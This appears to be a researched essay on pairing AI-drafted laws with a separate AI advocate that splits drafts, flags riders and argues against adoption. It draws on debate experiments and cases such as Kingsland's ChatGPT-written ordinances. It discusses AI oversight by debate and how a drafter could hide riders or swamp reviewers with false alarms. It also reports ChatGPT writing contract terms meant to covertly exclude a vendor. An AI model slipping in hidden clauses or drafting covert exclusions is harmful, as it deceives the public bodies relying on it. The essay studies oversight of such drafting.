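# Independent AI advocates against AI-drafted policy proposals

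## What an AI advocate against a proposal does

AI systems now draft laws, regulations and internal policies, and people decide whether to adopt them. *AI-Generated Law*, a May 2025 essay on the security technologist Bruce Schneier's website, recounts how the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance on water meters in 2023 that ChatGPT had written. People who can only approve or reject a finished text may approve clauses they never noticed. One possible remedy is a second AI system assigned to argue against the draft before the vote.

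The arrangement has three roles. The *drafter* is the AI system that writes the proposal, with or without a human sponsor. The *advocate* is a separate AI system that scrutinises the draft and argues against it to inform the reviewer. The *reviewer* is the person or body that decides whether to approve the proposal, reject it or send it back. Mauro Zamboni, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, gives a reason for this division of labour in an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zamboni on Artificial Intelligence in Legislative Governance* (2026). He argues that AI can supply legislatures with knowledge, but that the institutions with legislative authority should weigh competing interests and remain responsible for the result.

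The advocate splits the draft into parts that the reviewer can judge one at a time, flags riders (clauses that do not serve the stated purpose and pass because people want the rest), and argues against adoption. *Against Legislative Smuggling* (2026), a post on a personal blog, contains an invented bill that illustrates the work. The bill's stated purpose is emergency flood relief, and sections 1 to 7 provide it. Sections 8 to 11 change federal procurement rules, section 12 widens an agency's power to collect data beyond the emergency, and section 14 alters criminal penalties in another area of law. An advocate would separate these blocks and flag the ones that have nothing to do with floods. It would then argue against the flood relief itself, perhaps because the money duplicates an existing fund or goes to the wrong districts.

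A sponsor may ask for a rider in an AI draft, and *AI-Generated Law* warns that AI could help the powerful embed their preferences "surreptitiously", through loopholes that readers don't notice until the law takes effect. But a model's training may also introduce riders that nobody intended. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), a study in which AI models drafted constitutions, found that each of the six model families had a distinct distribution of clauses. Some clauses may therefore be in a draft only because that family of models tends to write them.

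### Why a yes-or-no vote is weak

Suppose a reform is worth +10 to the reviewer, the draft also carries a rider worth −6, and keeping the current law is worth 0. On a single vote, the package is worth +4, so a sensible reviewer approves it. With separate votes, the reviewer approves the reform, rejects the rider and ends with +10.

In this example, even a reviewer who has read every clause does best to approve the proposal. If the rider were worse, it would start to matter how carefully the reviewer read.

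| Rider's value to the reviewer | One vote, rider unnoticed | One vote, rider noticed | Separate votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | passes, +4 | passes, +4 | +10 |
| −12 | passes, −2 | fails, 0 | +10 |

Flagging protects the reviewer from the −12 rider, but the reform is lost along with it. Flagging does not help with the −6 rider. To avoid that one, the reviewer has to unbundle the proposal, either by voting on the parts separately or by sending the draft back to be split. An advocate cannot give the reviewer that power if the reviewer's rules don't allow it.

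This reasoning comes from the agenda-setter model of Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. One group, the setter, has a monopoly on proposals. Voters face a "take it or leave it" choice between the setter's figure for public spending and a fallback that the law fixes in advance. The setter wants to spend as much as possible, so it proposes the largest budget that a majority still prefers to the fallback. If a single voter would like to spend 100 and minds overspending and underspending equally, the setter can get 140 when the fallback is 60, and 180 when it is 20. A worse fallback leads to a bigger approved budget because the setter can threaten the voter with it. School budgets in Oregon worked roughly this way at the time. A district needed voters' approval to spend more than a statutory amount tied to its 1916 spending,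 and if they refused, it in effect got the statutory amount.

The same threat works on packages. If the current programme is about to expire and rejection would leave the reviewer at −5 instead of 0, any package worth more than −5 to the reviewer passes, so the rider can lower the reviewer's payoff by almost 15. On this reasoning, the best bill to attach a rider to is an urgent one with a deadline.

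Romer and Rosenthal model a vote on a single spending figure by voters who know exactly what they are voting on. Applying their model to a package of clauses with hidden contents is therefore an extension of it. They also leave out logrolling, the trading of votes. In a legislature, the clause that leaves one member 6 worse off may be what another member demands for supporting the reform. If the bill is split, the reform may fail, and the first member then gets 0 instead of +4.

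### Advocates, summarisers and critics

An AI advocate against a proposal looks for reasons to reject it. A neutral summariser describes what a draft contains, and its task doesn't require it to focus on the half page that matters in a 300-page bill, even if its summary is checked for accuracy. *AI-Voyager* (2026), a civic system for questioning bills, has a checking step that compares each claim with the passages cited for it. This step rejects a claim that the bill lacks some safeguard unless the sources cover enough of the bill to establish the absence. An advocate would need to meet the same standard, since it would be likely to object that a safeguard is missing.

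Like an advocate, a critic looks for faults, but it may agree with the draft. In *Adversarial Review* (2026), a workflow for checking computer code, one AI sub-agent reviews a change and another criticises the review but may agree with it. The reviewer learns something when such a critic finds nothing wrong. An advocate objects to every draft, good or bad, so the reviewer can learn only from the content of its objections.

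That has a drawback, whose size can be estimated from the earlier numbers. Suppose every draft contains a good reform worth +10, and a fraction *q* of drafts also carry a −6 rider. If the reviewer votes yes or no on whole drafts, the average result is 10 − 6*q*. Now suppose an advocate catches every rider, so the reviewer can vote on it separately, but also talks the reviewer out of the good reform in a fraction *p* of cases. The average becomes 10(1 − *p*), which is better only if *p* is below 0.6*q*. If one draft in ten has a rider, the advocate must mislead the reviewer less than 6% of the time to be useful. It would be more useful if some of the main reforms were bad, because its arguments would then prevent losses. Still, the value of compulsory opposition depends heavily on how often drafts contain something harmful.

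A model instructed to oppose a proposal may not keep opposing it. *Can AI agents make law?* advises anyone who studies adversarial role-play between models to check that the models' output stays consistent with their roles.

### Debate and consultancy

The closest well-studied oversight method to an AI advocate is debate, in which two AI systems argue before a less capable judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes it as a zero-sum game. Two agents see a question or a proposed action, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. One agent says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited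 passport takes only two weeks. The hope, which has some formal theory behind it, is that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

An advocate differs from a debater in this game in three ways. Irving and colleagues let both agents choose what to argue, and the two may even give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood, whereas the advocate's side is fixed. Their game is also a way of training AI systems, and a trained system can answer without a debate, while the advocate works on one particular draft at the time of the decision. Finally, a debater's opponent can answer back, but the drafter has already delivered its text, so a false alarm from the advocate goes unanswered unless the sponsor or the drafter gets a reply.

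Most of the evidence in later sections comes from debate experiments, which test whether hearing both sides leads a judge to the right answer. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments unfamiliar to most people. One pair concerned whether American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s constrained an existing market or concerned exploratory research. One copy of the model Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the true statement and another for the false one. Each had three turns of at most 100 words, and both wrote at the same time, seeing only the earlier rounds. The judge, a lay person or a weaker model, picked a statement and gave a confidence from 0 to 100, both before and after reading the debate. The researchers knew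 which statement was true, so they could score the picks.

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model, the consultant, argues for one answer with no opponent. The judge questions the consultant for the same number of rounds as in a debate, then chooses an answer. Carro and colleagues ran each item twice, once with the consultant on the true side and once on the false side, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right half the time. If judges do better after debate than after consultancy, the opponent is probably the reason. Carro and colleagues trace the consultancy baseline to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), an experiment that also assigned sides to its debaters instead of letting them choose. A reviewer who has only the draft and the drafter's explanation of it is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

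The parallel breaks down because policy questions often have no agreed answer to check against. Several careful readers could probably settle whether section 12 of a flood bill serves flood relief, but whether the relief is worth its cost depends partly on what people value. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, restricts its plan for debate to questions about AI research and excludes those that involve value judgements, as policy questions often do.

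### How separate is "separately trained"?

The least independent advocate is the same model as the drafter with a different prompt. *Adversarial Review* starts each of its sub-agents fresh, with no memory of earlier ones and only the context in its prompt. This would keep an advocate from inheriting the drafter's conversation with its sponsor, but both would still have the same knowledge and the same gaps. To make them more independent, a developer could give the two copies different additional training or use two different models of its own. An advocate from another developer would be more independent still.

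*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) supports using models from different developers to draft a proposal and to argue against it. The paper describes a rulebook for classifying conversations, which an AI revises while a person accepts, rejects or redirects the changes. It argues that models from one family share biases, so their agreement does not show that a rule is clear. Extending this from labelling rules to statutes takes some guesswork, but the differing clause patterns in the AI-written constitutions support the same conclusion.

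An advocate from a different developer may see flaws that the drafter's model family tends to miss, but it may also be too weak to find a subtle one. Irving and colleagues give both debaters the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, because debate needs opponents of roughly equal strength. A much stronger agent could lie in ways that the other cannot refute. Two copies of one model are equally strong, but they also share the same blind spots. Even an advocate from another developer is not independent if the bill's sponsor picks the model and writes its instructions.

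### Who has proposed it

The idea of having one AI find faults in another's work for a human decision-maker goes back at least to Irving and colleagues in 2018. They observed that an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to detect, and proposed that a second system point it out. If the answer were too long to read, such as a 100-page report, the debaters would reveal small parts of it, and one could warn of a danger in the report while most of the text stayed hidden. This resembles finding a rider in a long bill. As early as 2019, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* listed a policy question among those that AI systems might debate: which of two immigration policies does more social good.

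Eric Drexler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, proposed a broader division of labour that he calls the open agency model. Diverse AI models generate plans for large undertakings, such as building a factory or developing a drug. Diverse critics help people choose among the plans, and other systems carry out the chosen one in small steps. The critics compare and evaluate plans but don't have to oppose them. Drexler also stresses that he is describing roles, not the systems that fill them, so the same AI model could in principle both write a plan and criticise it. He discusses elsewhere whether such systems might collude.

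Nobody appears to have built and tested a system that performs all three of the advocate's tasks on policy drafts, and no published proposal seems to describe the full arrangement. *Against Legislative Smuggling* comes closest. Its "AI Legal Engine" would split a bill, flag the unrelated sections and recommend separate bills for them, but its author wants the engine to be neutral and would leave the merits of the law to people. *Red Teaming AI Legislation* proposes the adversarial testing that this design lacks. Testers would search bills about AI for ways to abuse them, as a motivated adversary would.

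The closest tool anyone has tried is the "policy critic" in *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a catalogue of ways to combine language models with formal rules. The critic compares an amendment's stated rationale with the decisions the amendment would change, and reports every decision that contradicts the rationale, with a verbatim quotation. In the worked example, a university intends to relax a language requirement only for applicants whose bachelor's degree was taught in English. The amended rule also admits an applicant with a German-taught degree and no language certificate, which the critic should report. The catalogue describes a trial on a university administration case with planted defects. Checking a rule's effects against its purpose is close to flagging a rider, but the trial used a rule far shorter than a bill.

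## AI-drafted laws in use and what their reviewers missed

We have no trial of an advocate, so the closest evidence comes from governments that already use AI drafters. Reporters have reconstructed a few cases in enough detail to show what the reviewers missed, so we can ask whether an advocate would have pointed it out. By far the fullest record comes from Kingsland, Georgia, a US city of about 20,000 people.

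### Kingsland, Georgia

In autumn 2026 the reporter Steven Hsieh asked more than 120 local governments for the chatbot transcripts behind their laws, for an investigation published in Transformer as *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026). Lee Spell, Kingsland's city manager since 2014, sent his whole ChatGPT history, which covered 1,974 sessions on a free account from November 2023 to September 2026. Spell often does work that a larger city would give to an in-house lawyer, a grant writer or a press officer. He told Hsieh that ChatGPT let him hand off the grunt work.

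Spell's use of ChatGPT grew from a few sessions a week in 2024 to several on almost every weekday by spring 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's summary of the investigation, *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*. In April 2024, ChatGPT wrote a policy on pregnant workers in about 15 seconds. In November 2025, Spell typed "Write a Title VI policy for the City of Kingsland", referring to a federal anti-discrimination law, and the council adopted the result 4–0 four days later. *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026), a summary by the AI Governance Institute, reports that only the contact details in ChatGPT's text had changed.

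A water ordinance from October 2025 shows how a short request can grow into a package of rules. Spell asked ChatGPT in one sentence for an ordinance on backflow, which is water running back from a customer's pipes into the public supply. ChatGPT wrote one, then offered a fuller version, then a resolution to set fees, then a guide for staff and customers. Spell answered "yes" each time. The conversation took three minutes, according to *El pueblo de EEUU al que gobierna ChatGPT*, a column in the Uruguayan newspaper El País. The council approved the package almost word for word two weeks later.

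Hsieh later asked Brian Gaddy, the city's water superintendent, about the fees. Gaddy said he had read the ordinance before it went to the council, but he did not recognise a $50 inspection fee. He said a $25 annual charge for registering each device was an error, because customers were supposed to pay it once. Over ten years, the error would raise the cost of registering a device from $25 to $250.

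Spell could not always say where a rule came from. An ordinance on tiny houses required them to be at least 152 metres (500 feet) from existing single-family subdivisions, and he could not remember whether he or ChatGPT had chosen the distance. El País reports that when he was asked the reasons for one decision in a resolution that suspended apartment building, he replied that you would have to ask GPT.

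The data-centre ordinance began on 23 December 2025. Spell had heard talk of a possible data centre, and Kingsland had no building standards for one. He found draft rules from DeKalb County, which includes part of Atlanta, and asked ChatGPT to rewrite them as "a new ordinance" for Kingsland. ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute. It sorted data centres into four sizes and set limits on noise, height and generator testing. Data centres of 100,000 square feet or more needed a special permit and had to stand 500 feet from residential land, or 300 feet in some cases. All data centres had to use closed-loop cooling, which recirculates the same water. Before the council voted on 9 March 2026, one member said, "I don't know who put it together, but that's really good work on that." The ordinance passed 3–0, with one member absent.

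The ordinance had at least three problems. It allowed large data centres in "Light Industrial and Heavy Industrial" districts, but Kingsland's code reportedly has no Heavy Industrial district. Another clause allowed other cooling systems with the city manager's approval, as long as an engineer vouched for equal water savings. Kingsland normally gives that approval power to its Planning Commission or council. Finally, the council had not held a public hearing, which Georgia law requires before a zoning decision.

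Eleven days after the vote, businessman Kirk Tovey applied to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park that could include data centres. In April, Emily Floore, who runs the river conservation group St. Marys Riverkeeper, told Spell about the missing hearing. Spell drafted an email to her and asked ChatGPT to "reword this without sound like we broke the law". The commander of a nearby naval submarine base then asked the city to hold off on Tovey's request, and Tovey withdrew it on 4 May.

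*Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (News4JAX, 2026) reported that the city published a notice the same day in which Spell apologised for an "unintentional procedural oversight". ChatGPT had drafted the apology too, and Spell had asked it whether the text looked AI-created. In the notice, the city proposed to suspend the ordinance for 90 days while staff worked out, among other things, how it fitted the city's zoning rules. On 11 May the council rescinded the ordinance 4–0 and stopped accepting data-centre applications for a year.

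### What an advocate would have caught

The table sets the advocate's three tasks against the Kingsland flaws. The entries are guesses, since nobody has run an advocate on these texts.

| Flaw | Splitting the draft | Flagging unrelated clauses | Arguing against adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 fee due every year instead of once | Probably, if the superintendent saw it as a separate item | No | Perhaps, as too high a charge |
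| $50 inspection fee that the superintendent did not recognise | Probably, on the same condition | No | Perhaps |
| Zoning district that does not exist | No | No | Yes, if the advocate had the city's code |
| City manager's power to approve other cooling systems | Probably | Unlikely | Yes |
| No public hearing | No | No | Only if the advocate knew how the council planned to adopt it |

The column for unrelated clauses is nearly empty. The fees were in a package about water connections, and the cooling exception was in an ordinance about data centres. An advocate that looked only for unrelated clauses would probably have approved everything.

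The fees are the best case for splitting. The city meant to collect one fee only once, but nothing in the text shows that an annual charge is wrong, so even a very capable model could not have caught the error. Gaddy knew what the city intended, but he missed the error when he read the ordinance and recognised it when Hsieh asked about that fee. An advocate that asked the superintendent about each charge separately might have led him to recognise it before the vote. This is a single instance, though, and a question from an investigative reporter suggests that something is wrong in a way that a routine list of forty clauses to confirm would not. The advocate would also have needed every document in the package, because ChatGPT had offered to set the fees in a separate resolution and the ordinance Gaddy read may not have contained them all.

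Finding the missing district takes less intelligence. Ordinary bill-checking software could compare every district named in the ordinance with the list in the city's code. The harm would probably have been small, because the ordinance also allowed data centres in Light Industrial districts, the zoning Tovey wanted for his land.

The city manager's power over cooling is harder to judge. It is relevant to the ordinance, and an engineer must certify the water savings as a safeguard. An advocate could still object that one official would decide alone what a public body normally decides, and that the same official submitted the ordinance. A council member might answer that a technical question about cooling doesn't need a public meeting. Both positions are reasonable and there is no error to correct, so the advocate's job would be to make the council choose.

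The hearing is a different problem because no change to the wording would have fixed it. An advocate would have needed the meeting schedule and the public notices as well as the draft. Spell told Hsieh that a hearing might not have been necessary, since the ordinance did not explicitly amend the zoning code, and the city maintained that it had advertised the ordinance properly. The DeKalb rules were more explicit. DeKalb County's *An Ordinance to Amend Chapter 27, Article 4 and Article 9* (2025), a November 2025 version of those rules, names the county's zoning code, Chapter 27, in its title. Spell's request for "a new ordinance" may have obscured the hearing issue by turning a zoning amendment into a free-standing law that looked less like zoning.

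Governments can make this mistake without a chatbot. Jones County, also in Georgia, rescinded its data-centre ordinances in November 2025, according to GPB's *Jones County rescinds zoning ordinances around data centers due legal issues* (2025). State law requires a notice in a local newspaper 15 to 45 days before the hearing, and the county had published its notice too late. AI may have sped up the drafting in Kingsland. A city lawyer who spent weeks adapting DeKalb's rules would have had more chances to ask which procedure applied.

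An advocate that only argued for rejection could also have done harm. Kingsland had no data-centre rules in March, and a developer was about to apply. If the council had voted the ordinance down, the city would still have had no rules when he did. Voters with a bad fallback are in the same weak position in Romer and Rosenthal's agenda-setter model. The council later found a better fallback in a one-year moratorium. The Current's *Camden set to vote on data center moratorium amid Kingsland rezone vote* (2026) reported that Spell himself recommended a moratorium before the May meeting. The most useful objection in March would therefore have been that the council should freeze applications and fix the ordinance first, which requires an advocate that can suggest alternatives.

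Unlike the voters in that model, a city council can normally amend an ordinance before voting on it, so Kingsland's members didn't have to accept a bad clause to get a good one. They seem not to have noticed the bad clauses, so pointing them out might have been enough to get them amended.

### The defence that people review every text

Spell rejects the idea that ChatGPT governs Kingsland. When Hsieh showed him evidence that the chatbot had written whole ordinances, he answered, "It may look that way, but every single ordinance does get human review." He also said the city will use ChatGPT's text as written if it needs no editing.

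The logs are consistent with his account, since they record only how long Spell spent with the chatbot, and a three-minute session could have been followed by several hours of careful reading over the next two weeks. The AI Governance Institute treats the short sessions and the unchanged text as a failure of oversight, but a draft can also go through unchanged because a careful reader found no fault with it. Mila Gascó-Hernández, a professor at the University at Albany who studies AI in local government, told Hsieh that she sees public employees use AI output without reading it or adapting it to local conditions. Her observation makes it more plausible that nobody read the text, but she was not describing Kingsland.

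The backflow ordinance is more damaging to Spell's defence because a human did review it. The city's own expert on the subject read it, and the package still went through with a fee that he considers a mistake. Even if every ordinance receives human review, residents may therefore still know little about whether anyone understood each clause.

Officials elsewhere have offered a related defence, that politicians have always voted on words they did not write. Marvin Arrington Jr., a commissioner in Fulton County, Georgia, compares AI to the staff, attorneys and legislative templates that elected officials already use. The comparison has some merit, since Spell might also have named a district that Kingsland lacks if he had copied DeKalb's rules by hand. But a council that has doubts about a clause can ask the lawyer who wrote it, or the county that used it first, what it is for. Nobody could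 give Kingsland's council a reason for the 500-foot rule on tiny houses. An advocate would at least reveal that gap before the vote, since "why 500 feet?" is an obvious question for an opponent.

### Porto Alegre, the federal government and Fulton County

Councillor Ramiro Rosário hid the fact that ChatGPT had drafted Porto Alegre's water-meter ordinance. He told the Associated Press in 2023 that he had asked it for a law to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen meters. He put the text to his 35 colleagues unchanged and revealed its origin only after they had passed it. They missed who had drafted the law, which doesn't mean they missed a bad clause. The law was short and had one subject, so an advocate would have found little to split. The case mainly shows that a council can't tell from the text alone that AI drafted it.

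The US Department of Transportation plans to use AI on a much larger scale. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department intended to draft federal regulations with Gemini, Google's AI model, and that its general counsel had told staff the aim was rules that were good enough, not perfect. This plan is not evidence that the drafts will contain errors. Federal agencies also usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to the important ones, which gives outsiders a chance to object. Kingsland's residents did not have that chance. An AI advocate could take part without any change in the law, because anyone may submit a comment. The agency would then have to answer the advocate's serious objections in writing, so its false alarms would not go unanswered.

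In Congress, the problem is the volume of AI-drafted bills. Politico reported in August 2026 on the load they place on the House Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose nonpartisan lawyers put members' proposals into legal form. A chatbot makes a bill easier to write but no easier to check, so work shifts from the members' offices to the lawyers. An AI advocate that added ten pages of objections to every bill would give these lawyers even more to read. An advocate would help only if its objections were short and mostly correct, or if it spared the lawyers some checks they now do themselves. Even this case offers little detail about particular bills, and Transformer describes the publicly known examples of AI-written legislation as "short on specifics".

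In September 2026, Fulton County Commissioner Dana Barrett said that AI had written four resolutions on the commission's agenda, which concerned public comment and ethics standards. Her evidence was the output of an AI detection tool, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Should officials use AI to write laws?*. WSB-TV's *Use of AI in legislation puts county commission at odds* (2026) describes her claim as being that AI had drafted the items "fully or partially". Arrington, who had introduced three of the four, neither confirmed nor denied it, and complained that Barrett had used AI to accuse others of using AI. Another sponsor, Commissioner Ellis, said that he uses technology to refine his own thoughts and that the County Attorney's office reviews all work. The commission tabled the resolutions or did not vote on them.

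Detection tools make mistakes, so Barrett's evidence for AI authorship is weak, and no one in the public argument identified a faulty clause. She worried more broadly about what could "slip into our legislation sort of undetected". She wants a committee in which people debate and edit AI-drafted text, and Arrington is writing a policy of his own. An AI advocate would make part of this dispute unnecessary, because it can challenge a bad clause whoever wrote it. Reviewers would still want to know which model drafted the text so they could choose an advocate from a different developer.

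### Planted clauses and the choice of cases

These cases involve haste, mistakes and undisclosed authorship, but none shows a model inserting a rider for its own ends. In the clearest example of a deliberately slanted text, from Bellingham, Washington, a person asked for the slant.

A city employee in Bellingham asked ChatGPT for contract requirements that would favour one software company, VertexOne, and "exclude" a competitor, Origin SmartCity, "without explicitly saying so". Some of ChatGPT's wording appears verbatim in the city's requirements, according to KNKX's *Bellingham staffer asked ChatGPT to ‘exclude’ vendor from city contract* (2026). VertexOne won the five-year, $2.7 million contract after bidding $1 million more than Origin SmartCity, which the city's scoring committee had ranked second. It is unclear whether the AI-written text affected the result. The city began an independent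 investigation, and the mayor said there was more context than the messages showed.

The technique used in the contract would also work in a law. A requirement written to exclude a single company can look relevant to the purchase, so a search for unrelated clauses would miss it. An AI advocate would have to check who loses under each requirement and whether the city needs it. The advocate would also have to work for someone other than the employee who wrote the prompt.

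Chat logs are good evidence of this kind of intent because they contain the person's instructions, but they are poor evidence of a model's intent. If Spell never asked for the power over cooling systems, ChatGPT may have adapted it from DeKalb's draft, or added it because similar ordinances often give such powers to an official. One unrequested clause is not enough to distinguish these explanations from a hidden aim. Better evidence would be a model repeatedly adding clauses that served the same outside interest across many drafts, whatever its users had requested.

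The published cases are also a poor guide to how often AI drafting goes wrong. Hsieh filed more than 150 records requests. Some governments refused, citing legal privilege, many were still searching when he published, and a handful sent screenshots of a few sessions. Kingsland's response was the exception. Bellingham became prominent for a similar reason. KNKX's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) drew on requests to nearly a dozen cities for two years of ChatGPT logs, and it focused on Bellingham and Everett because they gave the fastest and fullest answers.

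This selection could make AI-drafted laws look worse or better than they are. Reporters have more reason to write about a faulty ordinance than a sound one, and more than 40% of American public-sector employees used AI at work in 2025, so there may be many unremarkable AI-drafted rules that nobody has written about. But an official who hands over 1,974 conversations probably thinks he has little to hide, and the governments that refused may have worse records. To measure the error rate, researchers would need a random sample of ordinances, with human-drafted ones for comparison, but they would have trouble telling the two groups apart. Washington State advises agencies to label AI-generated documents, yet none of the records KNKX reviewed had a label.

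## Splitting a draft and finding hidden riders

An advocate has to split a draft before it can separate the riders from the rest, and clause numbers are a poor guide to where to split it. Suppose a city wants to stop rented electric scooters from blocking its pavements, and an AI drafter has written an ordinance with eight clauses. One rider is in a definition, and another is spread across two clauses that each look harmless alone.

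### A scooter ordinance in eight clauses

| Clause | What it provides | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The purpose is to keep rented scooters from blocking pavements | – |
| 2 | A "rental scooter" is any wheeled device, powered or not, that someone offers to the public for short-term use; an "operator" is anyone who offers one | – |
| 3 | Every operator needs a permit, which costs $4,000 a year | 2 |
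| 4 | Riders must leave rental scooters in marked bays; the operator pays $50 for each one left elsewhere | 2, 7 |
| 5 | Operators must send the city the route, times and account number of every trip, to help it place the bays | 2 |
| 6 | The transport director may waive any requirement for any operator | 3, 4, 5 |
| 7 | One company will build and maintain the bays under a 15-year contract | – |
| 8 | Data that the city receives under this ordinance are "transport records" under section 40 of the city code | 5, section 40 |

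The advocate starts by breaking the text into separate decisions. Clause 7 covers both whether to build bays at all and whether to give one company the work for 15 years. The council may want the bays without the contract, so the advocate splits the clause. This step can go wrong if the AI misreads the draft's formatting. Maryland's legislature, for example, strikes a line through text that a bill would repeal. The State of Maryland warns that standard AI tools miss the line when they extract text from a PDF, and so treat repealed law as new law.

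Next, the advocate maps which clauses depend on which, as in the last column. It can do this by deleting each clause in turn and checking what stops working. Without clause 7 there are no bays, so clause 4 would charge operators $50 wherever their scooters stood. The rest of the ordinance works without clause 8, so the council can easily remove that clause. Most of the ordinance relies on clause 2, which the council can narrow but not drop.

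In a long bill, software would have to map how the definitions depend on one another. *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026) did this for several American bills, looking for circular definitions and for terms that depend on many others. In the Fair Credit Reporting Act, "consumer report" and "consumer reporting agency" refer to each other, and the ambiguity has contributed to a long debate about both terms. The American Privacy Rights Act, a 2024 bill, has 60 defined terms, and "sensitive covered data" relies heavily on the rest. A small change to one of those could therefore alter what the whole bill protects.

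The advocate then asks how each clause helps to keep pavements clear. Only clause 8 has no plausible answer. But the drafter also wrote the purpose, and if clause 1 had read "to regulate shared transport and fund its administration", clause 8 would have passed. An advocate should therefore take the purpose from a source outside the drafter's control, such as the council motion that asked for the ordinance.

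Clause 8 looks like a filing rule, but its effect depends on section 40. Suppose the council passed that section years ago so that app developers could buy bus timetables, and it lets the city sell "transport records" to anyone. Clauses 5 and 8 together would then let the city sell a record of where each scooter customer went. If the council voted on every clause separately, it might approve clause 5 because the data are useful and clause 8 because it looks routine. Splitting the draft by clause number would then help the rider pass, so the advocate has to present the two clauses as a single question about whether the city may sell people's trip records.

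A draft is harder to compare with existing law when it lists only the words to be changed. In *Pakosta*, a January 2026 report by Estonia's public broadcaster ERR, justice minister Liisa Pakosta gave the example of an instruction to change "and" to "or" in one subsection of an act. She said that even trained lawyers struggle with texts full of cross-references, and that her ministry was preparing rules to make amendments show the full text. An advocate could apply the changes and show the reviewer the law before and after.

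The advocate finds the rider in clause 2 by writing out the definition wherever the ordinance uses the term. Clause 3 then requires a $4,000 permit from anyone who offers the public any wheeled device, powered or not, including a charity that lends bicycles. No clause mentions bicycles, but the charity might close its scheme, and the scooter companies would then lose a free competitor. The sponsor could reply that bicycles block pavements too. The council might agree, but it would know that the ordinance covers bicycles when it votes.

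Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, and Bruce Schneier use the term "microlegislation" for small changes like these, which lawmakers hardly notice but which benefit a lobbyist's client. According to The Washington Times (2023), the two warned that AI could instantly generate and analyse alternative versions, a task that takes a team of lobbyists days or weeks. They had not yet seen a lobbying firm use AI this way. As one defence, they proposed using AI to detect unusual lobbying spending around an amendment. That might draw attention to clause 2 even if nobody had worked out what it did.

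Comparing a draft with other bills can also reveal where a clause came from. Reporters had linked bills in six states to a model bill that Workday, a large human resources company, had reportedly developed and promoted. Pham and colleagues found another in a seventh state, Oklahoma. A council would probably read its definition of "rental scooter" more carefully if it learned that the definition came from a scooter company.

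Clauses 6 and 7 serve the stated purpose, but the advocate should flag them anyway. Clause 6 lets one official exempt a favoured company from every rule. Clause 7 is hard to reverse, because a later council could repeal the ordinance and still owe the company money under the contract.

A model's leanings may affect which clauses it flags. In *Kes valis ChatGPT riigikokku?* ("Who elected ChatGPT to parliament?"), Kruusmaa compared ChatGPT's answers with those of 1,304 Estonians surveyed in 2018. ChatGPT gave a 99% probability to the view that the government should have the right to film people in public places. Slightly more than half of the Estonians agreed, and 27% were strongly opposed. A model with that leaning might not flag clause 5.

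The advocate could then put four questions to the council. Should the city introduce permits and parking bays, for powered scooters only? Should it collect trip data, and if so, may it sell them? Should the director be able to waive the rules? How long should the contract run?

### Ten false alarms for three riders

With eight clauses, a few mistaken flags do little harm. Suppose instead that a bill has 200 clauses, three of which are riders, and that the advocate flags 90% of riders and 5% of harmless clauses. On average, it flags 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 riders and 0.05 × 197 = 9.85 harmless clauses. The reviewer gets about 13 flags, and only about one in five is correct. AI critics also invent faults, so some false flags may describe problems that are not in the text.

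A reviewer who checks every flag still finds 90% of the bill's riders while reading only about 6% of its clauses. But a reviewer who has time for only five flags, picked at random, will see an average of 1.1 riders. The reviewer may also assume that the 187 unflagged clauses are safe. If the advocate's misses are independent, there is a 27% chance that those clauses include at least one rider.

The ratio gets much worse when riders are rare. If one bill in ten contains three riders and the rest contain none, the advocate raises about 37 false alarms for each correct flag. A reviewer who has dismissed 37 flags in a row will probably not study the next one closely.

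Some riders are split across two clauses, so finding them means checking clauses in pairs. A bill with 200 clauses has 19,900 pairs, and a 5% false-alarm rate per pair would produce almost 1,000 false alarms. If the dependency map links only 300 pairs, the advocate can check just those and raise about 15 false alarms, but it will miss any rider whose two halves aren't linked on the map.

A drafter that wanted a rider to pass could exploit this by adding strange but harmless clauses. If it added twenty and all were flagged, the share of correct flags would fall from 22% to 8%. Bills may also grow longer without any such plan. *AI-Generated Law* points out that AI can outline rules for dozens or thousands of special cases. At the same false-alarm rate, a bill with 2,000 clauses would produce about 100 false alarms.

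Apsakaleidja, an Estonian AI tool that finds errors in draft laws, rated 102 of 112 listed bills as high risk, according to Assodigitale's *Estonia scopre un vuoto fiscale sui casinò online*, an Italian summary of a WIRED article. Its maker, Luukas Ilves, admits in *From Slip-Up to Solution* that some of the "high risk" items are "very pedantic". Many of the flags may be correct, but a label that applies to 91% of bills is almost no help to a busy legislator choosing which ones to read.

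Maryland saves attention in a more promising way, by sending each item to someone who can judge it quickly. Its Legi-Assist tool compares the roughly 2,000 bills in each session with written profiles of more than 120 state agencies, and every morning it sends each agency a ranked list of the bills that affect it. The state built the tool partly because official synopses often leave out fine-print clauses. Maryland says agencies are now much less likely to miss such clauses, but it gives no error rates. An advocate could likewise send a flag about trip data to a privacy officer, or one about a water fee to an official like Kingsland's superintendent.

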